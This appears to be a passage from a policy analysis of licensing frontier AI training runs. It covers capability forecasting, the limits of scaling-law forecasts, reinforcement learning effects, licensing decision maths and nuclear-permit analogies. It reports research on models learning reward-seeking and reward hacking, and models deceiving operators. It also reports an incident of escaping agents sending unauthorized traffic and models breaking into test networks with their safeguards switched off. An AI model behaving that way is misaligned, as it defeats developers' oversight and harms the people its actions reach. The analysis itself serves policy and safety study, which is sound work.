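OpenAI wanted GPT-4's training to be predictable because it could not tune such a large run by trial and error. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this kind of error curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It calls the prediction highly accurate and shows the match on a graph, but gives no percentage error. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, which would be too late for a licensor. It could have made the prediction before the run, because the method used none of the run's results.

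The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. For this it used a different formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

As computation grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero, the value at which the model solves every problem every time. OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

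OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It could estimate a pass rate only for problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This restriction would be serious for a licensor, because the abilities that might justify refusing a run are probably ones that small models lack.

In one published result, extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change for GPT-4. The task, called Hindsight Neglect, requires a model to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

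GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on exams was also uneven. It scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, up from GPT-3.5's 1, but both models scored 2 in English literature. On two American high-school mathematics contests, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the harder one, up from 30, but only 30 on the easier one, down from 36. A forecast that GPT-4 would be better overall would have been correct but of little use for predicting its score on any particular exam.

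OpenAI wrote that accurate prediction was important for safety. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same. A licensing law like Salvador's would require developers to register such forecasts.

Meta's forecast for Llama 3 came closer to what a licensor would need, because its method can produce a test score before pre-training starts. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), engineers trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. They used these to predict how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers on a test, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score.

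To fit the S-shaped curve, Meta added results from the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's computation. These results were much closer to the target, although Llama 2 had been trained on a different mix of data. Meta shows the result for the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where the forecast was slightly too low.

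| Model | What the developer predicted | Computation of the small models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss on internal code | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's | Highly accurate |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval pass rates, without the 15 hardest problems | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's | Accurate, but too high for the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 405B | ARC Challenge score | At most 1/3,800 of Llama 3's, plus Llama 2 models for the score curve | Slightly too low |

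The ARC Challenge was a fairly easy test of the method. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9 percent and the 70-billion version scored 94.8, so both were on the flat upper part of the curve, where errors in the predicted loss have little effect on the predicted score. A close forecast on a test where the 405-billion model scored around 50 percent would have been stronger evidence for the method.

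The small training runs behind these forecasts took little computation. Ten runs of 10^22 FLOP would have added less than 0.3 percent to the computation for Llama 3, so a licensor could reasonably ask any frontier applicant for such runs. But both companies had designed their training to behave the same way at every size. Meta chose a standard architecture over one that might have made training less stable, and avoided complex reinforcement learning because it tends to be harder to scale. A developer trying a new design would have less reason to trust forecasts from its small runs.

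Meta found that adding mathematics problems near the end of pre-training raised its 8-billion-parameter model's results on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, by 24 percent, but the improvement for its 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A developer that had assumed the same benefit at both sizes would have predicted too high a score for the larger model.

### Sudden abilities and unreliable test scores

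Hindsight Neglect might have been a rare exception. Since 2022, researchers have disputed how common such surprises are, in a debate over "emergent" abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, every model below a certain size does no better than chance, so the smaller models' scores can't be used to predict that larger ones will improve.

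Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the choice of measure can create the jump. Simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a task has 20 steps and earns credit only if the model gets every step right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent |

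The model improves steadily at each step of the task, but its score on the whole task stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracked individual steps would anticipate the improvement. A licensor would still care about the whole task, as Anderljung and colleagues argued, so the forecaster also needs to know how many steps the task has and whether a model can recover from a mistake.

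Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the most likely wrong answer 25 percent, so it chooses correctly. If a larger model gives the right answer 40 percent and the same wrong answer 45 percent, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To predict the score, a developer has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

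In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the best count of how often score forecasts might work. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 (39 percent) did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply. Many of the 46 tasks were established tests that researchers use routinely.

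Lourie and colleagues also compared ten of these tasks with results from a separate project, where three showed a different trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The two teams had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss to show one.

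Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. An applicant could therefore make its forecast look stronger by picking a convenient measure, unless the licensor fixed the measure beforehand.

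The 39 percent figure doesn't translate directly into a success rate for license applications. Meta successfully extrapolated an S-shaped curve with help from its Llama 2 models, although Lourie and colleagues counted a steep S-shaped rise as hard to extrapolate. On the other hand, they classified the tasks after seeing all the results, which is easier than predicting them. The models they studied were also tiny by frontier standards, with at most 1 billion parameters in the second project. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems, and recommend that developers check that a curve works for a particular task and setup before relying on it.

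*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small runs can predict, similarly concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. It also cites a finding that loss tracks ability well across model sizes and architectures if the pre-training data stays the same. An applicant that planned to reuse its previous data could therefore make a stronger case for its forecast. But developers often improve a model by improving its data. Meta, for example, cited better and more varied data as one of the main reasons for Llama 3's gains.

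### When the gains come after pre-training

All these methods start from pre-training, which was reasonable for the models of 2023. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, GPT-4's base model did as well on average as the post-trained version. A good forecast for the base model would therefore also have been a good one for the product, at least on those exams.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 weakened that link, because much of their advantage in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss does not reflect this later gain. Two models with the same pre-training loss could differ widely in mathematics and coding because one developer spent more on reinforcement learning or had better problems to train on.

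To forecast the gain, a developer needs to know how reinforcement learning produces it. The method can only reward answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. Suppose a model tries each problem 64 times. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one answer earns a reward. If it succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, the chance is only 6 percent. At one in a million, there would almost never be a success to reinforce.

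*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on how much this starting point matters. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers varied how likely a model was to show a target behavior. In one task, the target was an exact quotation, so they could measure its probability precisely and see at once whether training had worked. They fine-tuned one version of the model to produce the quotation 20 percent of the time and random lines of film dialogue otherwise, so that they could compare it with versions that started from a different probability.

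A developer with a finished base model could use the same approach, giving the model a hard hacking problem 1,000 times and counting the successes. Even three or four successes would be a warning that reinforcement learning might make the ability reliable. Before pre-training there is no base model to test, so an applicant would have to rely on its previous model or on small ones, which might never succeed. The applicant would also have to specify the rewards and the training problems, because the result depends on them too.

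Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out those the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the second view. It tracked a model's features (internal patterns that researchers can identify and adjust) before and after training. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected features in the later layers that control the format of the model's answers. Adjusting those features directly, without the training, recovered about 80 percent of the improvement. The paper also cites work that supports the first view, including evidence that long training can extend what a model can solve.

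If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, as the first group argues, tests of the base model could miss some of them. Repeated tests of the base model could reveal most of what the finished model will do if reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. Even then, training could make the model much more dangerous, for example if it went from finding a working attack once in 1,000 attempts to finding it every time.

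### The jump in hacking ability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

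Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides using known hacking tools, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. But the conditions helped them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes the results less relevant to what ordinary users can do with the models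 but is the right condition for judging a capability forecast.

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and did not expect such quick success. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the tests, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." That was a loose forecast, with no date or probability. But the people who held it had built the network themselves and had been testing frontier models for years, so few licensors would be better informed.

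Before it released Astra, OpenAI warned the public that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model under its safety policy, because of strong results in preliminary tests. That rating is for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models one level lower, as "High". The institute later judged that its own results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. The warning relied on tests of a model that OpenAI had already trained, so it would have helped a licensor decide about release or internal use, but would have come too late for a decision on whether to start the run.

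The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Tests of individual hacking skills gave little sign of how large the jump between the two models would be.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94 percent | 100 percent |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85 percent | 100 percent |
| Evading detection | 51 percent | 52 percent |

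These differences look modest beside the change from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy. An attack on a whole network needs many actions to work in sequence, so small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of success, which may explain part of the gap. Scores on the tests of separate skills were also already near the maximum, so those tests could not show how far GPT-6 Astra's abilities exceeded what they measured. Irregular found a sharp increase overall, and Astra solved one of its longer scenarios that no OpenAI model had solved before. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so its results are less alarming than the institute's.

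The older model's failures would also have been a poor guide. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26 percent, because a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of failing all ten. A record of how far each failed attempt got would be more informative. If GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the last stage of the attack several times, a forecaster would have had good reason to expect the next model to finish.

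A developer also cannot predict a score on a test that does not exist when it applies. The institute began building its harder networks after the April result, so an earlier application could not have included a predicted score for Zero Energy. It could have predicted scores on the older tests, but the new models might have passed those too easily for the results to measure their ability. For hacking at least, a developer might do better to forecast something more general, such as the length or difficulty of the attacks a model can complete, which officials could still measure with tests built later.

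### Predicting behavior

A capability forecast predicts what a model can do when given a task. A licensor might also want to know how the model will tend to behave, such as whether it will deceive its operators or cheat on its work. Such behavior does not necessarily increase with capability, so a curve that predicts a model's scores on hacking tests would not predict how often it hacks without permission.

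Apollo Research, a nonprofit known for testing models for deceptive behavior, has moved much of its effort from testing to prediction. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it wrote that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, affect models' behavior.

Reinforcement learning research's main contribution to forecasting so far is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published on December 3, 2026. They introduce a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. They tested the framework on several models and training setups, and they hope measurements will replace the verbal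 arguments that now dominate the subject.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reached a related result a few weeks earlier. They showed that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

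Covariance measures how much two things vary together. If answers with a certain trait tend to earn more reward, training makes the trait more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader wants. These answers succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others 50 percent. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that include this reasoning rises to 11.8 percent after the first round. If the advantage lasts, the share reaches about 81 percent after 20 rounds. If these answers succeeded 55 percent of the time instead of 60, it would reach only 43 percent. As with test scores, a small error in an early measurement can lead to a large error in the forecast.

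Soubki and colleagues found that their equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models. This supports using the equation to monitor a run. It is weaker evidence that the equation can forecast a run before it begins, because the estimates depend on how the trait and the reward vary together in the model's current answers, and that relationship can change as the model learns.

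A more general prediction may be easier to make. Van der Weij and colleagues expect that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that instead of the task its developers intended. Programming exercises and medical questions can both reinforce reward-seeking, but training on medical questions doesn't reinforce a trick that works only in a programming exercise.

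*Physics of RL* makes the same prediction using a simplified mathematical model, and adds a scaling law. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still take over if the training is varied enough. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line. The paper presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis, and a toy model cannot show where the line would fall for a real run.

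The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In December, a researcher writing as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

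The attempt was a course project by one person, so it does not overturn the original result. Olmo 3's training may also have been shorter or less varied than o3's, in which case van der Weij and colleagues' theory would predict a weaker effect. An applicant could still measure traits in its own previous model and describe how varied the next run's training would be. Measurements from another company's model would be much weaker evidence, since a pattern found in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3.

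## What forecast would justify granting or refusing a license

A licensor would have to grant or refuse each license based on these uneven forecasts. If few planned runs are dangerous, most refusals will be wrong even when the forecasts are fairly accurate, and the burden of proof can affect the decision more than the forecast does.

### From planned resources to possible harm

A licensor that refuses a training run because the model would be too dangerous relies on three linked claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

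| Claim | Evidence before training | Evidence only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The planned resources will produce a certain ability | Results from smaller models, tests of the previous model, expert forecasts | Tests of checkpoints and the finished model |
| Someone, or the model itself, could do serious harm with that ability | Studies of how attacks work, trials with existing models, expert estimates | Trials with the new model, records of misuse |
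| The safeguards would not prevent the harm | Security inspections, drills, attacks on the previous model's safeguards | Attacks on the new model's safeguards |

For the first claim, some of the most useful evidence arrives after a run has begun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports a method that uses measurements from training to predict whether a model will exploit flaws in its scoring, which is called reward hacking. Given one case where reward hacking followed and one where it did not, the method ranks the first as riskier 82 percent of the time. The method could help a licensor decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to let it start.

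The second claim depends less on the new model than on the world around it, so officials can study it before anyone applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a gang extorting small businesses with ransomware, and break it into steps like collecting email addresses, writing the malware and fooling an employee. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI and how much a model with certain benchmark scores would help, then combine the results. Researchers have applied this to nine cybersecurity risk models. Loss of control has no comparable record of past cases, so estimates of its risk would rest mostly on expert opinion.

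As for the third, nobody can test how well a model refuses dangerous requests until there is a model to attack.

Errors in the three estimates multiply. Suppose a licensor puts the chance that a run produces a dangerous ability at 10 percent. It thinks that without safeguards the ability would lead to a disaster in any given year with a probability of 5 percent, and that the safeguards have a 20 percent chance of failing. These invented figures imply a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000:

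0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The extremes are unlikely, because all three errors would have to be in the same direction. But Ziosi and colleagues report that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year counts as unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, and this range extends well above and below that limit.

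### When most refusals would be wrong

Errors in the first claim alone can lead to many wrong decisions. In another invented example, developers plan 100 runs, 5 of which would produce a model above some danger threshold. A forecast correctly flags 80 percent of those 5 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95. If the licensor refuses every flagged run, it stops 4 dangerous runs and about 9.5 harmless ones, so only about 30 percent of its refusals are right. It also lets 1 dangerous run through.

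The forecast is still informative, since a flagged run is about 26 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one. Most refusals are wrong because harmless runs are far more common than dangerous ones. The next table keeps the forecast's accuracy the same and changes the number of dangerous runs.

| Dangerous runs out of 100 | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Dangerous runs approved | Refusals that are right | Cost ratios at which the forecast is worth following |
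|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 7 percent | 12 to 446 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 30 percent | 2.4 to 86 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 67 percent | 0.5 to 18 |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 89 percent | 0.13 to 4.5 |

The harm ratio is the harm from approving a dangerous run divided by the harm from refusing a harmless one. If 5 of 100 proposed runs are dangerous, refusing the flagged runs stops 4 dangerous ones and blocks 9.5 harmless ones on average, which is worthwhile if the ratio is at least 2.4. Refusing the other runs as well would stop the last dangerous one but block another 85.5 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 86. The licensor therefore does best to approve every run if the ratio is below 2.4, refuse only the flagged runs if it is between 2.4 and about 86, and refuse every run if it is higher.

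Much of the disagreement about licensing may come from different estimates of this ratio. Someone who fears human extinction might put it in the millions, in which case no forecast of this quality could justify approving any run, while someone who mainly fears falling behind China might put it near 1 and approve them all. Better forecasts would only slowly widen the range in which the two could agree to follow them.

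The ratio also depends on what the licensor does with a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attempts to forecast whether a model will memorize a particular text. If a warning is missed, the developer trains a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A licensor could reduce the harm from its own false alarms by responding to warnings with tighter security or extra tests instead of refusing the license.

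The licensor would also struggle to learn how accurate its forecasts were. At ten decisions a year, which fits Belfield's estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, it would need a decade to see 100 runs. If five of those runs were dangerous and the forecasts caught four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 28 to 99 percent. The licensor would know even less than this in practice, because nobody finds out how a refused model would have turned out.

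### Who has to prove what

Laws rarely specify a cost ratio, but they assign a burden of proof, which has a similar effect. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting development above a compute threshold unless the developer supplies affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the test more definite by having regulators set risk thresholds and developers show that their work stays below them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the job the same way. This arrangement is attractive because developers know the most about their own plans. However, *Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

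The opposite rule would require the licensor to show that a run is dangerous. This would protect developers from officials' speculation, but the licensor would have to find its evidence in the developer's own files. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which would make this burden hard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to stop development if its model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and it cannot reduce the risk. If a licensing rule used the same wording, the licensor would also have to prove that attackers had no other way to succeed.

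Either rule can lead the licensor to make the same decision about every run, regardless of the forecast. In the example with 5 dangerous runs, a flagged run has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous and an unflagged run has a chance of about 1.2 percent. If applicants had to show that the chance was below 1 percent, the licensor would refuse all 100 runs. If the licensor had to show that a run was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would approve all 100.

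A staged rule postpones the decision by letting the run start under agreed precautions and requiring the developer to get permission to continue past each checkpoint. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that a board pause runs that exceed their forecasts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the staged approach to a hypothetical government-run project. Staff would have to present a safety case before each new stage. They would also report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders time to react.

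The further apart tests are, the more of a training run's computation can take place after the last one. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Within one run, the doubling rule could leave up to half the computation after the last test, the fourfold rule up to three quarters, and the sixfold rule up to five sixths.

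Suppose the licensor lets all 100 runs start and tests each at the halfway point. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would stop 4.5 dangerous runs and 4.75 harmless ones, so about half the stops would be right. The licensor could instead test only the runs that the forecast flagged. If the forecast and the test make unrelated mistakes, about 88 percent of the stops would then be right, but 1.4 dangerous runs would finish instead of 0.5. Either way, every dangerous run would get halfway, so the data center would need good security from the first day.

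### A safety case for a model that does not exist yet

Mark and Scher write that approval regulation would require developers to present a safety case for a model's release before they start developing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described rudimentary safety cases as feasible at the time, but said that safety cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs.

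*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. Developers typically argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe rests on careful choices made throughout its design as well as on tests. An AI developer could similarly record its decision to train a model in a way that limits its knowledge of weapons, or its reasons for avoiding an architecture that would hide the model's reasoning. A licensor could review such decisions before the run.

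An applicant might make claims like these:

| Claim | Support before training | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and insiders cannot steal the weights | An inspection and an attempted break-in by hired experts | A successful break-in |
| The training data contains no detailed instructions for making pathogens | An audit of the data | Finding such instructions |
| The model's hacking skill will stay below a stated level | A forecast from smaller models, with a margin for error | A checkpoint that scores above the level |
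| The developer can halt the run within an hour | A drill | A failed drill |

Only the claim about hacking skill requires a forecast of the model's abilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin in such judgments, to allow for weak tests, later model improvements and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out. They also point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, with a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, and express them as model abilities instead of probabilities of harm.

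Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline such as their competitors' models. A licensor that did this could approve a series of small increases without noticing the total. If each of 20 successive models raised the risk by 10 percent over the one before, the last would be 6.7 times as risky as the starting point. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would reveal the total increase.

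Feakins and colleagues also criticize proposals for a separate pretraining safety case, because decisions at different stages affect one another. A licensor could avoid the problem by treating the application as the first version of a document that the developer must keep revising until it retires the model.

### Permission to build a reactor

Nuclear regulators have decades of experience approving plants before they are built. Under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a construction permit before the applicant supplies all the technical details. The applicant must describe the proposed design and its main safety features, and have a research program for any feature that still needs work. The commission must find reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle the open safety questions before construction is due to end, and that the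 plant can operate at the proposed site without undue risk. The permit does not approve the safety of any feature unless the applicant requests that approval. To run the plant, the owner needs a separate license based on the final design. The newer reactor rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set much the same conditions.

The first contested application under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The company wanted to build a new type of reactor about 35 miles from Detroit, and an expert committee had been noncommittal about its safety. Three labor unions argued that the government had to make a definitive safety finding before construction. The court instead accepted a more tentative finding about the "general type" of reactor, partly because the technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve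 existing problems while they built the plant.

Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that officials would find it hard to refuse a license once a company had spent millions on a reactor: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk, that officials could not consider its investment in deciding on the operating license, and that the company could raise the reactor to full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

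The reactor, Fermi 1, did have an accident in October 1966. According to the NRC's history of the plant, operators were raising the power when a zirconium plate came loose and blocked the coolant to some of the fuel. Two fuel assemblies started to melt. Alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down by hand, and no abnormal release followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that the zirconium was there to protect against a meltdown, so the plant's reviewers had approved a safeguard that caused the accident it was meant to prevent. Monitoring during a gradual increase in power helped contain the damage.

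A training license could use the same tentative finding, list of open questions and stepwise increase. But the danger starts earlier in AI training than in nuclear power. A reactor under construction has no chain reaction to control, so a mistaken permit mostly costs money until the plant starts up, whereas a half-trained model already works, and someone can steal it or use it. Some conditions that nuclear law leaves for the operating license would therefore have to apply to AI from the start of the run. Douglas's worry about momentum applies fully to AI, since a developer halfway through a billion-dollar run would press hard for permission to finish.

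Nuclear licensing also moves much more slowly than AI development. In March 2024, TerraPower submitted a 14,000-page application to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC issued the permit on March 9, 2026. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, the technical review finished nine months early, and the owner expects to complete construction in 2031. If an AI developer had to wait two years for a license, competitors would have long surpassed its planned model before training could begin.

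### A formality or an arbitrary veto

This gives critics a strong argument. A licensor that accepts developers' uncertain forecasts will approve almost everything, making the license a formality. Feakins and colleagues call the equivalent failure in safety cases "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to do anyway. A licensor that distrusts the forecasts has to refuse almost everything or make exceptions, and without good evidence those exceptions may depend on who is applying. In the original example, a refused developer could truthfully say that seven in ten refused runs would have been harmless.

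Supporters can reply that the most useful conditions of a license do not depend on predicting what a model can do. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels. A company at the third level can probably keep out criminal syndicates and insiders. No company had reached that level in September 2024. Inspectors could check a company's security level before any run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar case for registering risky research plans in advance, even though it considers the effects of research inherently hard to predict. Screening would catch accidental violations, and anyone who skipped it would struggle to claim they didn't know the rules.

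A licensor could also test whether a developer can stop a training run. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask for a named person who can halt the work, and for a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". An inspector could order a halt without warning and measure how long it took.

The ability to stop a training run is of little use if nobody recognizes a reason to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the company's escaping agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule that halts a run at a certain test score would rely less on engineers' judgment during the run. Someone would still have to choose the test and the score, but they could do so before the run and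 set the same rule for every developer. Choosing a security level also requires a forecast, because the right level depends on how dangerous the model might become. The licensor could avoid that forecast by requiring the highest practical level for every covered run, but this would make harmless runs more expensive.

The reply is therefore a better argument for a license with conditions than for a power to refuse a secure, well-monitored run because of what the model might be able to do. Such a refusal is easiest to justify when the developer's previous model already has the dangerous ability. A larger successor to a model that can break into hardened networks will very probably be able to do the same, so the share of dangerous runs is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. The licensor would then need little skill at forecasting abilities, but it would still have to judge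 how much harm the successor could add and whether the safeguards would work. A consistent standard might also stop every leading developer at once.

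## Whether licensing would keep new developers out

A licensor that cannot rely on forecasts would have to base licenses on conditions it can check, such as secure data centers, outside audits and tests during the run. Some of these cost almost as much for a small run as for a huge one. Critics have argued since 2023 that a training license would be a high barrier to entry, the economic term for a cost or rule that makes it harder for new firms to compete.

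### What a newcomer would pay

Suppose compliance costs $10 million per run, for security work, audits and the staff who write the application. That is 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run and 20 percent of the cost of a $50 million run.

Waiting for a license could cost more. Suppose both developers rent their chips at $2 an hour each and have already signed the contracts when they apply. The licensor takes 60 days to decide, the limit in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. Meanwhile, the larger company can use 90 percent of its chips for other work, such as serving customers, but the startup has nothing else to run.

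| | $1 billion run | $50 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Rent per day | $4.8 million | $480,000 |
| Rent wasted in 60 days | $28.8 million | $28.8 million |
| Compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total as a share of the run | 4 percent | 78 percent |

The startup could avoid most of the waste by applying before it rents, but only if it knew when the decision would come. A reliable deadline might help it more than a waived fee, but it is doubtful that a government could keep to one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the budget of CAISI, the US testing center, at $15 million. It estimated that the center needed at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI plan had already assigned it, which did not include licensing.

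A newcomer would also score badly on the 2024 bill's criteria for resources, reputation and past forecasts. Mowshowitz warned that such scoring could lead to "generally locking out newcomers", or to refusing a permit to someone like Elon Musk. He also noted that the bill exempts existing systems, so a newcomer might need all four permits for a model no better than one an established company already sells.

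Drafters could lower some of these barriers. A licensor could count the experience a startup's engineers gained at earlier employers toward its license. It could also certify data centers instead of their tenants, as Smith and Salvador both envisioned. A cloud company would then pay for the guards and cameras and spread the cost over many customers.

### How large the compliance cost might be

The $10 million in the example could be far too high. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict early draft of Europe's rules, which required testing, outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

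| Training computation | Total investment in the model | Compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42 percent |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07 percent |

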